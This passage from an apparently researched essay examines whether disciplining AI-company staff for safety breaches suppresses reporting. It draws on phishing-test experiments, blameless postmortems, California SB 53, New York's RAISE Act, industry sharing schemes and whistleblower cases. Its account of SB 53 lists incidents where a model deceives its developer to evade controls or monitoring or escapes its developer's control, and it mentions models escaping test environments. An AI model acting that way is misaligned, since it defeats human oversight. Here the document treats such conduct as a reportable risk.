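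The severity of punishment had a correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in studies of malicious or partly malicious acts, and 0.24 in the others. This difference would be expected if thieves consider the risk of punishment more than people who forget to lock a screen. But only one of the studies concerned a fully malicious act, so most of the evidence in the first group comes from acts such as unauthorised access. The correlation for the certainty of punishment did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results give some support to punishing deliberate breaches more severely than slips, but they provide little evidence about professional theft of trade secrets.

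These studies measured whether people followed the rules, but not whether those who broke them told anyone. A company would need to know both, even if the deterrent effect were strong.

### Punishing people who fail phishing tests

Phishing tests come closer to an answer. In phishing, an attacker sends a message to trick people into opening a harmful link or typing a password into a fake website. Many organisations send their staff imitation phishing emails to see who clicks, and some punish those who do.

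The practice is common in Britain. CREST, a research centre on security threats, surveyed people who run security awareness programmes and found that over 90 per cent of organisations used sanctions, including mild ones such as making people retake an online course. According to another CREST article, 42 per cent of organisations had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches.

The best experiment on the effect of a threat is in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 4,554 employees of a Swiss company with about 60,000 staff to nine groups, and sent each person three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. In some groups, people who typed their login details into the fake website saw a training page. In others, they received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean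 compulsory training. People in a control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers people who failed at least one test.

| What happened after a failure | Clicked in two tests | Clicked in all three | Entered login details in two tests | Entered them in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning copied to the manager | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

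The warning produced statistically significant reductions in both clicking and entering login details. It also reduced clicking more than the training page did, but not the entering of login details. Lain and colleagues think the benefit came mainly from the reminder rather than from deterrence, since people in the control group didn't know they had done anything wrong. A fourth group, in which the same email went only to the employee, would have helped to separate the effect of embarrassment before a manager from that of a reminder. Lain and colleagues also promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting phishing and saw no benefit.

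Two other experiments found that harsher treatment reduces repeat failures. *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2020) reports a field experiment in which punished employees were less likely to fall for phishing again. More senior employees were more likely to fall for it, whatever the treatment. In a laboratory study, CREST docked the performance pay of people who failed. They became harder to trick, but they were also more anxious and thought the treatment less fair. A brief training message also made people harder to trick, without these side effects.

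Doing nothing after a mistake also carries a risk. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university employees. People who clicked in one test clicked in the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Most of the gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking also seemed to raise a person's chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because they learned that nothing bad happened. This gives some support to the fear that leniency makes people careless. Better training pages, which appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email, largely removed the effect without punishment.

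### What silence costs during a real attack

A password test identifies careless employees, but in a real attack what matters is how soon somebody reports it. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) gave more than 14,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails and followed them for 15 months. The employees kept reporting throughout, and their reports allowed the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly.

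The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations not to reprimand people who struggle to recognise phishing. In *Phishing attacks*, it warns that users who fear reprisals "will not report mistakes promptly, if at all". It says that punishing people for clicking on a test email from their own employer is close to entrapment. It also advises employers to count how many people reported a test email as well as how many clicked, because an employer that seems to value having no problems encourages people to keep quiet about them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the centre would rather people felt able to admit to a click without embarrassment and the security team thanked them for it.

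This is sensible advice from people who deal with attacks, but it is not a measurement. CREST notes that some of the supposed harms of phishing tests, including less reporting in the long run, have not been tested directly. The closest evidence concerns trust. Ryan Wright, who studies information technology at the University of Virginia, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that a large field experiment had found that phishing tests can make people feel betrayed and see their security team as a source of harm. He mentioned GoDaddy, a web hosting company that tested its staff with an email linking to a $650 holiday bonus. Those who clicked got extra training instead of the bonus.

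Companies could run the missing test with data they already hold. The platform that Hydari and colleagues studied recorded both clicks and reports, and an employee could click on an email and then report it. A company could threaten discipline in some departments, chosen at random, and compare the share of clickers who reported the email there with the share in other departments. If the threat reduced clicks but made those who still clicked much less likely to report it, the company might detect real attacks later than before.

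One person's silence does more harm when fewer people could have spoken up. In the university data, staff clicked on 12.5 per cent of test emails and reported 5.6 per cent. If people decide independently, the chance that nobody reports an email is 0.3 per cent when it reaches 100 people, 56 per cent when it reaches ten, and 79 per cent when it reaches four. A company can therefore usually catch a mass attack even if fear keeps some of its staff quiet. An evaluation run by four people is much more like an attack that targets a few staff, since one frightened engineer may be the only person who noticed the problem.

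### How a blameless postmortem works

Software engineers faced the same problem. They change a large website many times a day, some changes break it, and the person who made the change usually knows most about what went wrong. In a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described how the company let engineers whose actions had contributed to an accident give a detailed account of it without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued that an engineer who expects a reprimand will leave out the details that explain the failure, and that the same failure will then probably happen again.

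Google set out a similar practice in its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or a failure that monitoring missed, so they can call for one routinely, without accusing anyone. The people who dealt with the incident draft the document together, and senior engineers review it. At Etsy, a trained facilitator, ideally someone who had no part in the incident, ran the postmortem meeting.

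The group first assembles a timeline from logs, graphs and chat messages. The people involved then add what they saw, expected and assumed at each point. Etsy taught its facilitators to ask "how" rather than "why", because people who hear "why did you do that?" tend to defend themselves. The aim is to reconstruct how the situation looked at the time, before anyone knew the outcome.

The evaluation team in the first section tested last week's version of a model instead of the one the company was about to release. An invented timeline of that case might look like this.

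| Time | What happened | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:05 | The training team saves a new version of the model. The label "candidate" stays on the old one until someone moves it by hand | A message confirming that the new version is ready |
| Tuesday 14:10 | An engineer starts the safety evaluation on "candidate" | The label, without a version number |
| Wednesday 09:30 | The results arrive and a manager approves the release for Friday | A pass on every test |
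| Friday 08:50 | A colleague notices that the scores match last week's exactly | Two reports side by side |
| Friday 09:15 | The team stops the release | The version number, in a log file |

A disciplinary investigation could end quickly with the finding that the engineer had failed to check the version. That would be true, but the next engineer would see the same label. In the postmortem, the team asks why a competent person would have believed that the evaluation was running on the right model. They find that labels don't move automatically, that the evaluation screen hides version numbers, and that the release form records whether the tests passed but not which model was tested. These conditions would mislead other people too, and may already have done so, which gives the team a reason to check earlier releases.

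Each remedy then goes into the system where engineers track their ordinary work, with an owner and a priority. One engineer makes the label move automatically, another puts the version number on the screen, and the manager who approves releases changes the form. A remedy without an owner is only a suggestion, like the ones the midwife made and never got a reply to. Google's template also has a heading for where the team got lucky. Here the team would write that a colleague happened to have last week's report open, so readers would know that no safeguard caught the mistake.

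The engineer must still explain to colleagues in detail what they did, and may have to help repair the system. Google asks reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. That assumption is usually correct when a website goes down.

### Do the reviews work?

Software companies have adopted postmortems widely, but nobody appears to have tested them in a controlled trial. Advocates most often cite evidence from DORA, a research group that surveys people who build software and that Google has owned since 2018. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), written by DORA's founders, reports early results from more than 23,000 responses over four years. The surveys used the sociologist Ron Westrum's idea that organisations differ in how freely information moves through them. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as that colleagues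 actively sought information and that nobody punished the bearer of bad news. Teams with high scores also reported better software delivery, measured by how often and how quickly they release changes and how soon they recover from a failure.

The surveys can show that blamelessness and good software delivery go together. The link appeared across many companies and several years, so it is unlikely to be chance. It also counts somewhat against the fear that engineers who aren't blamed become sloppy, since their teams would then probably deliver worse.

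They cannot show that one caused the other. The same person usually described both the culture and the results, and someone who likes their team may rate both too highly. Success might also make teams more tolerant, since a team whose changes rarely fail has little reason to blame anyone. Good managers or generous budgets could improve both. Using companies' release records would reduce the first problem, and following teams before and after a policy change would help with the others.

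The surveys also didn't measure exactly what an AI developer wants to know. They covered the flow of information in general, so a team could score well without ever writing a postmortem. Recovering quickly from an outage, which users notice within minutes, also differs from discovering that a model has been misbehaving unnoticed for a month. The studies make it reasonable for AI companies to try blameless reviews, but they are weaker evidence than the railway results.

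### What a blameless review can hide

People's decisions create the conditions that contribute to a failure, and a postmortem can leave those decisions out. Suppose the evaluation team had asked for two more days to check its results, and an executive had refused because a competitor was about to release a model. The postmortem might list "time pressure" as a contributing cause without explaining where it came from. Readers would learn that an engineer had misread a label, whether or not the engineer was named, but not that an executive had decided to accept the risk.

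This can happen without any conspiracy. Engineers write the document, and the managers who read it have a say in their promotion. The remedies also have to fit a system for tracking engineering work, which suits a missing version number much better than an unrealistic release date. Fixing the label is worthwhile, but the executive can still refuse the next request. If repeated often enough, such reviews would protect managers more reliably than engineers, because engineers have to explain their actions and managers do not.

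J. Paul Reed, an engineer who writes about incident reviews, has argued that people blame one another by instinct, so a company that declares its meetings blameless may only hide the blame. A manager could, for example, say nothing in the meeting but still hold the mistake against the engineer at the next pay review. Reed prefers reviews in which people admit the tendency to blame and watch for it.

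Dropping the protection would make this worse, since engineers who fear for themselves are even less likely to write about their managers. A better remedy is to record decisions on the timeline as facts, such as "The release committee refused a two-day extension on Monday." The committee can then explain what it knew and assumed, just as the engineer did. If a senior decision is in question, somebody outside the team's chain of command should run the review, and an executive should be responsible for any remedy that only an executive can carry out. HHS similarly wants employers to apply sanctions consistently to everyone, including management.

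### The security case for firm rules

An engineer who breaks a website can usually restore the previous version within minutes, but security teams worry about losses that nobody can reverse, above all the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train its safeguards away. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 kinds of attack that could lead to theft, including some that rely on insiders.

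The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows why security teams hesitate to assume good intentions. According to the US indictment, Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems into a notes application on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. When Google asked about some uploads in late 2023, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but he did not mention his earlier uploads. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

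If staff who admit to copying files could never face discipline, a thief could escape punishment by confessing to a small part of the copying as soon as investigators came close. A promise of immunity should therefore require a full account, given before the person knows of an investigation, and the company should check that account against its logs. These conditions do little harm to honest engineers, most of whom would rather have someone check the logs than remain under suspicion.

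A company also loses almost no safety reports by punishing thieves, because thieves were never going to file any. The finding that severity matters more for malicious acts also supports punishing thieves, though that finding is limited.

The weights of a leading model take up a lot of storage, so a company that monitors its network has a fair chance of noticing a copy leaving. But a training method may fit into a single conversation, and nobody may ever trace the leak. When leaks are that hard to trace, one fixed penalty for "mishandling confidential information" cannot both deter thieves and get honest engineers to report their own leaks. The company needs a heavy penalty for the first and, by the earlier inequality, almost complete forgiveness for the second.

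Such a penalty would do the most harm in the cases that matter to safety staff. A researcher alarmed by a transcript may paste it into the wrong chat channel while looking for someone who understands it. Technically, that researcher has disclosed confidential material, as a spy has. Disciplining them like a spy would do nothing to stop theft, and their colleagues would learn to keep strange transcripts to themselves.

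## What must AI developers report, punish and protect?

No AI law or code adopted in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to discipline an employee for breaking a safety policy. That duty comes from the security standards and privacy rules in the previous section, and from companies' own handbooks. AI laws mostly require developers to report serious harm to the government, and some also forbid retaliation against staff who warn of danger. They don't require developers to report most near misses, and none clearly protects an engineer who admits to a harmless breach of a safety rule.

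### Harm that companies must report

California passed its main law on advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. These developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

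- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

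The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

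Only the deception clause covers events that have hurt nobody. A strange transcript might qualify if the deception was real and the danger was great enough. An open connection, a skipped evaluation or an unread alert would not qualify on its own. A break-in to another company's computers during a test would not qualify either, if the model injured nobody and did not deceive its developer.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, summarises the deadlines in the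 New York law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act |
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents | The same four kinds of incident | Serious incidents |
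| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | The company may amend its report | | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start if engineers keep quiet. In New York, it can start as soon as the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by putting off a decision. In both states, someone inside the company usually has to speak up before the period starts.

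New York and California require little detail in incident reports. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, a New York report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same. The EU's Code requires more. Under Commitment 9, signatories describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and what they did to correct it, which amounts to a short postmortem. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

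Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. These duties concern content generated for the public, and would not normally cover a fault in a test environment. The Future of Life Institute reports that China also has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers.

California may soon require more reporting from AI developers. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to expand incident reporting. Their recommendations were due on 16 November, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

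### Fines for companies

SB 53 fines companies rather than their engineers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can be fined for failing to follow it or for failing to report an incident.

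SB 53 requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. This is the closest the law comes to mentioning discipline. Written warnings could meet the requirement, but so could training, automatic checks or blameless reviews.

The fines give the company a choice much like the engineer's. Suppose its framework promises that every test environment is sealed. When the engineer admits to the open connection, managers learn that the company may have broken state law. They do not have to report the breach, because it is not a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not guarantee a smaller fine if they do, so the company cannot count on a low *k*, in the notation of the second section.

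SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how well they follow their frameworks, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that has heard of no breaches can more easily claim in good faith that there were none, so managers who want to keep that defence have a reason to limit how much they ask about breaches.

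This incentive is probably weak. A harmless slip would bring a small penalty or none, and even the maximum is minor for a company with revenue above $500 million. Managers may worry more about embarrassment. A company can most easily avoid both by promising less in its framework, though if it makes a material change, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

### Does the law protect the engineer?

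SB 53's own whistleblower protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests whether models can break into computers probably qualifies, but a colleague who maintains the templates for test environments may not, even though the faulty setting is in the template. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations of SB 53.

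The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. A connection that harmed nobody would seldom meet the first test. It might meet the second, because a large developer violates those rules when it fails to follow its own framework. The engineer's protection may therefore depend on where the company wrote the rule. An engineer who admits making the connection is reporting a violation of state law if the framework requires sealed environments, but only a breach of company policy if that requirement appears just in the staff handbook.

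SB 53 forbids the company from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information, but even a protected report does not give the engineer immunity for the breach. If the engineer goes to court and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

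The engineer could reasonably argue that, if the chance of detection was only 10 per cent, the company would probably never have known about the connection without the report, and so could not have punished anyone for it. But a court might decide that the breach was itself a reason for discipline, however the company learned of it. An engineer deciding whether to write to the safety team cannot rely on winning that argument two years later.

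Other parts of the law are more useful. A court can temporarily block a punishment, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel where covered employees can anonymously report the same two subjects if they believe in good faith that there is a problem. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

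The midwife who never got a reply would have welcomed the monthly update. Anonymity protects people less when they report their own mistakes, because only a few people could have made them. It also makes it harder for them to prove later that they came forward, which matters if the company gives credit for self-reporting.

New York gives the engineer no comparable protection. The final RAISE Act leaves out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed California by passing its own advanced AI law, SB 315, which forbids retaliation on similar grounds and requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates.

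The EU's Code treats the matter as one of culture, and Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and making the policy easy to find. An engineer at a company that does this will at least know the policy's terms, but those terms may still let the company give the engineer a warning for the open connection.

### Who should hear about near misses?

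The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments exchange what they know continually and usually by choice. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than incident reporting does.

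It argues that broad reporting duties would bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague criteria differently, so nobody could compare their reports. It also cautions that companies may share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It therefore opposes forums in which sharing a problem triggers a duty to report it, and calls for clearer legal protection for companies that share.

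That last argument applies the case for blameless reporting to companies. The Forum's members want roughly the same treatment from governments that an engineer with an open connection wants from them. If Anthropic or Meta would keep quiet about a near miss for fear of a regulator, their engineers can be expected to do the same for fear of a manager.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and favoured reporting near misses more strongly. They cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A system that collected only reports of major harm would have missed more than 99 per cent of those incidents. The ratio may differ for AI, and Wei and Heim make the comparison only conditionally.

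Like the Forum, Wei and Heim found that near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary and need clear definitions. They warn that one scheme can seldom serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer information to a body that might fine them. They differ from the Forum mainly over who should be able to report. They suggest that governments and industry bodies consider taking near-miss reports from employees, users and the public, whereas the Forum has tested sharing only among its member companies. Under the Forum's arrangement, outsiders learn of the engineer's open connection only if the employer decides to tell them.

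The Forum's agreement, which members signed in March 2025, is also too narrow to cover most near misses. It covers flaws that could compromise a model, such as ways to bypass its safeguards; threats of unauthorised access or manipulation; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. It might cover a model that was unexpectedly good at escaping a test environment. It does not cover a team evaluating the wrong version of a model or leaving a warning unread for a week, although other companies could easily make the same mistakes.

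According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute points out that an update in February 2026 did not disclose which companies had shared information or what kind they had shared. Secrecy may be necessary when the information shows how to break a model's safeguards, but it also means that outsiders have to take the value of voluntary sharing on trust.

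Voluntary schemes can also fail because too few organisations join. Only 23 of about 800 American railways had joined the close-call scheme, according to a 2022 figure that Wei and Heim cite. They also doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are already reluctant to reveal technical details. They also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run several of aviation's schemes.

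Companies exploit unclear definitions to avoid mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim describe car makers who told investigators that faults were not safety defects, including one that later recalled cars for the same faults. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about breaches. This is good evidence for precise definitions, but it concerns breaches that exposed people to harm, so it does little to settle how to treat near misses.

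Denmark is a better test, because its controllers have a legal duty to report losses of separation, most of which hurt nobody. The duty came with immunity, and the air traffic service was able to use the thousand or so reports it received in the first year. That counts against the Forum's fear of too many reports, at least for events that are easy to define. A regulator could require AI developers to report such events, including a live connection in a supposedly sealed environment or a safety evaluation run on the wrong model. The Forum's fear is more justified for odd transcripts, because a duty to report anything strange would produce either thousands of reports or none.

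Wei and Heim also describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, because no harm resulted. Immunity for honest slips is sensible, but the lack of harm is a poor reason to grant it. That reasoning would also excuse people who were reckless but lucky, whom Marx wanted to hold responsible.

California's reporting system is better suited to accountability than to learning. Companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not bring the enforcement lawsuits. But that office may pass reports to other state agencies, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to use reports against whoever filed them. Employees who go outside the company can report to the attorney general, who can sue their employer. From January 2027, both offices must publish anonymized yearly summaries, which will provide the first official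 figures on how many reports the law produces.

### What companies promise their staff

Since the law leaves so much to the employer, the engineer's position depends largely on company policy. The Future of Life Institute compared these policies using public documents and companies' survey answers up to June 2026. It scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mostly from international whistleblowing standards, and gave zero where it found no information. The table shows the average scores for five companies.

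| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Companies earn marks for having written policies, whether or not they follow them. The institute could not check companies' claims, so it had to assume they were true. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Its staff can read Google's Code of Conduct, which forbids retaliation against employees and the wider workforce, but much of the company's score comes from what it told the institute privately. Small differences between the top three companies' scores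 therefore mean little.

Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will manage severe risks. Staff can report anonymously and exchange messages with the investigators. In February 2026 the company added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which would suit an engineer unsure whether an open connection counts. But the reporting policy covers only these breaches. AIWI notes that Anthropic deals with other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published.

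Such a policy also covers less if the company weakens the framework behind it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework replaced some binding promises, including one about considering a pause in development, with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still includes such recommendations. Because Anthropic never promised to follow them, an employee who points out that it is ignoring one is not reporting a breach.

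OpenAI publishes its whole policy on raising concerns. It received full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic received none for either. SB 53 entitles some of Anthropic's staff to monthly updates, so Anthropic's policy may offer them less on this point than the law requires. OpenAI got only 2 out of 10 for protecting staff who report that the company misled outside evaluators, regulators or the public. It told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, but not internal reports or reports to regulators.

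Meta summarises its whistleblower policy in its Code of Conduct but keeps the full text internal. It told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its own safety framework, confidentially or anonymously. All reports will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Both are well placed to fix problems, but some reports will presumably be about work they are responsible for. James Reason would have kept the people who receive reports separate from those who can punish.

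xAI has no public policy and did not answer the 2026 survey, so its score rests on earlier answers. The company has stated that employees may tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". An engineer who connected a harmless test to the internet last month has no such threat to report.

None of the 29 points concerns immunity for one's own mistakes. The closest is whether a policy protects people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. All five companies got full marks for this, even xAI. Such a policy protects a researcher who mistakes a harmless transcript for a dangerous one, but not an engineer who correctly reports the open connection and caused it. A company could score 10 on every point and still give that engineer a written warning. The survey covers discipline only for people who retaliate against whistleblowers.

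The institute also grades the companies' safety frameworks, using criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates such frameworks. SaferAI considers whether a company identifies risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds for them, plans how to reduce them, and makes someone clearly responsible. It counts a safety-oriented culture and openness about incidents under the last of these. A panel of independent experts gave each company a letter grade, without fixed weights for the criteria, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D. These grades cover far more than reporting, so a company could improve its grade by setting better thresholds even if its engineers were still afraid to admit missing one.

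Some of the companies' own commitments to tell governments about incidents are weaker than the law. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although SB 53 requires notification. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic has a procedure for deciding whether an event meets the Californian or European definition of an incident, and for reporting it by the deadline.

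All nine companies in the Index scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by counting how many reports were anonymous, how long investigations took and how many people suffered retaliation for reporting. They also scored zero for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation ends. Without this information, an engineer who wants to know how the company treated people who reported mistakes has to ask colleagues.

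## Does discipline silence staff at AI companies?

Engineers who ask colleagues how OpenAI treats people who speak up will hear about the two researchers it dismissed in 2024 and the three more it dismissed in October 2026, both times over its confidential information. Four of the five have said publicly that they think the real reason was something else, and have described their side in detail. OpenAI has given only general reasons, so neither outsiders nor other staff can tell who is right, but staff still have to decide what to report.

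### Is a busy hotline a bad sign?

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Their paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), used records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for American companies. If frequent reporting had mainly been a sign of misconduct, those companies should have faced more lawsuits. A year with few internal reports therefore may not mean that discipline is working.

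The finding resembles Edmondson's from the nursing units and has a similar weakness. A well-run company may both encourage reports and stay out of court, so the reports themselves may not have prevented anything. Stubben and Welch also measured hotline use by staff, which is only indirectly related to how harshly each company disciplined people. Even so, the result should make executives more hesitant to treat a year with few reports as good news. AI companies do not seem to publish the figures needed for a similar comparison, so most of the evidence about them comes from individual disputes.

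### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by thezvi from that June, reprints his statement that the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise it. He understood that he would lose equity he had already earned if he did not sign within 60 days, but he refused. OpenAI promised to change its policy, though thezvi objected that it had only said it did not intend to enforce the agreements people had already signed.

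These terms applied to people who were leaving, so they were not discipline. They could still keep current staff from learning what happens to someone who raises a problem, because former employees are usually the freest to describe it. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was fit to publish. This was one former employee's impression, and it concerned publication, which a company can restrict without discouraging anyone from reporting a broken safeguard.

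In June 2024 Kokotajlo and others published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of earned equity for making it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
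- no retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven current and former OpenAI employees among the signatories, and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The only current employee of any AI company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The anonymous signatures are some evidence that staff fear retaliation, but four people are a tiny fraction of OpenAI's staff. Platformer complained that the group offered few details, though confidentiality agreements could also explain that.

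Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in general but objected to the fourth demand. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, including some that could be dangerous. He also thought it would damage an understanding that had served staff at AI companies well, which was that they could talk publicly about catastrophic risk as much as they liked, provided they did not share confidential information. This is a strong argument, because a company that expects its safety researchers to leak will show them less, and they will then find fewer failures. But the understanding only works if everyone knows what counts as confidential.

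Leopold Aschenbrenner's case suggests that staff at OpenAI could not raise security concerns without risking discipline. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop espionage, particularly by China. He said he sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so. By his account, investigators then went through his communications, and the leak they cited was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. He also said the company told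 him that the security memo was the reason he was being dismissed and not just warned.

If that is accurate, sharing the document would normally have brought a warning, and the memo raised the penalty to dismissal. The inequality in the second section assumed that a report could not increase the sanction. Here, a report about one subject increased the sanction for breaking a different rule. Most people who have worked at a company for a year have broken some rule about documents, so anyone thinking of raising a concern would have to consider what a search of their messages might find.

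In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit in which an engineer claims that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised safety and bias problems with its chatbot, Grok. These are allegations by people who lost their jobs. They cannot be used to estimate how often companies retaliate, because staff who raised concerns and kept their jobs rarely make the news.

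### Three dismissals in October 2026

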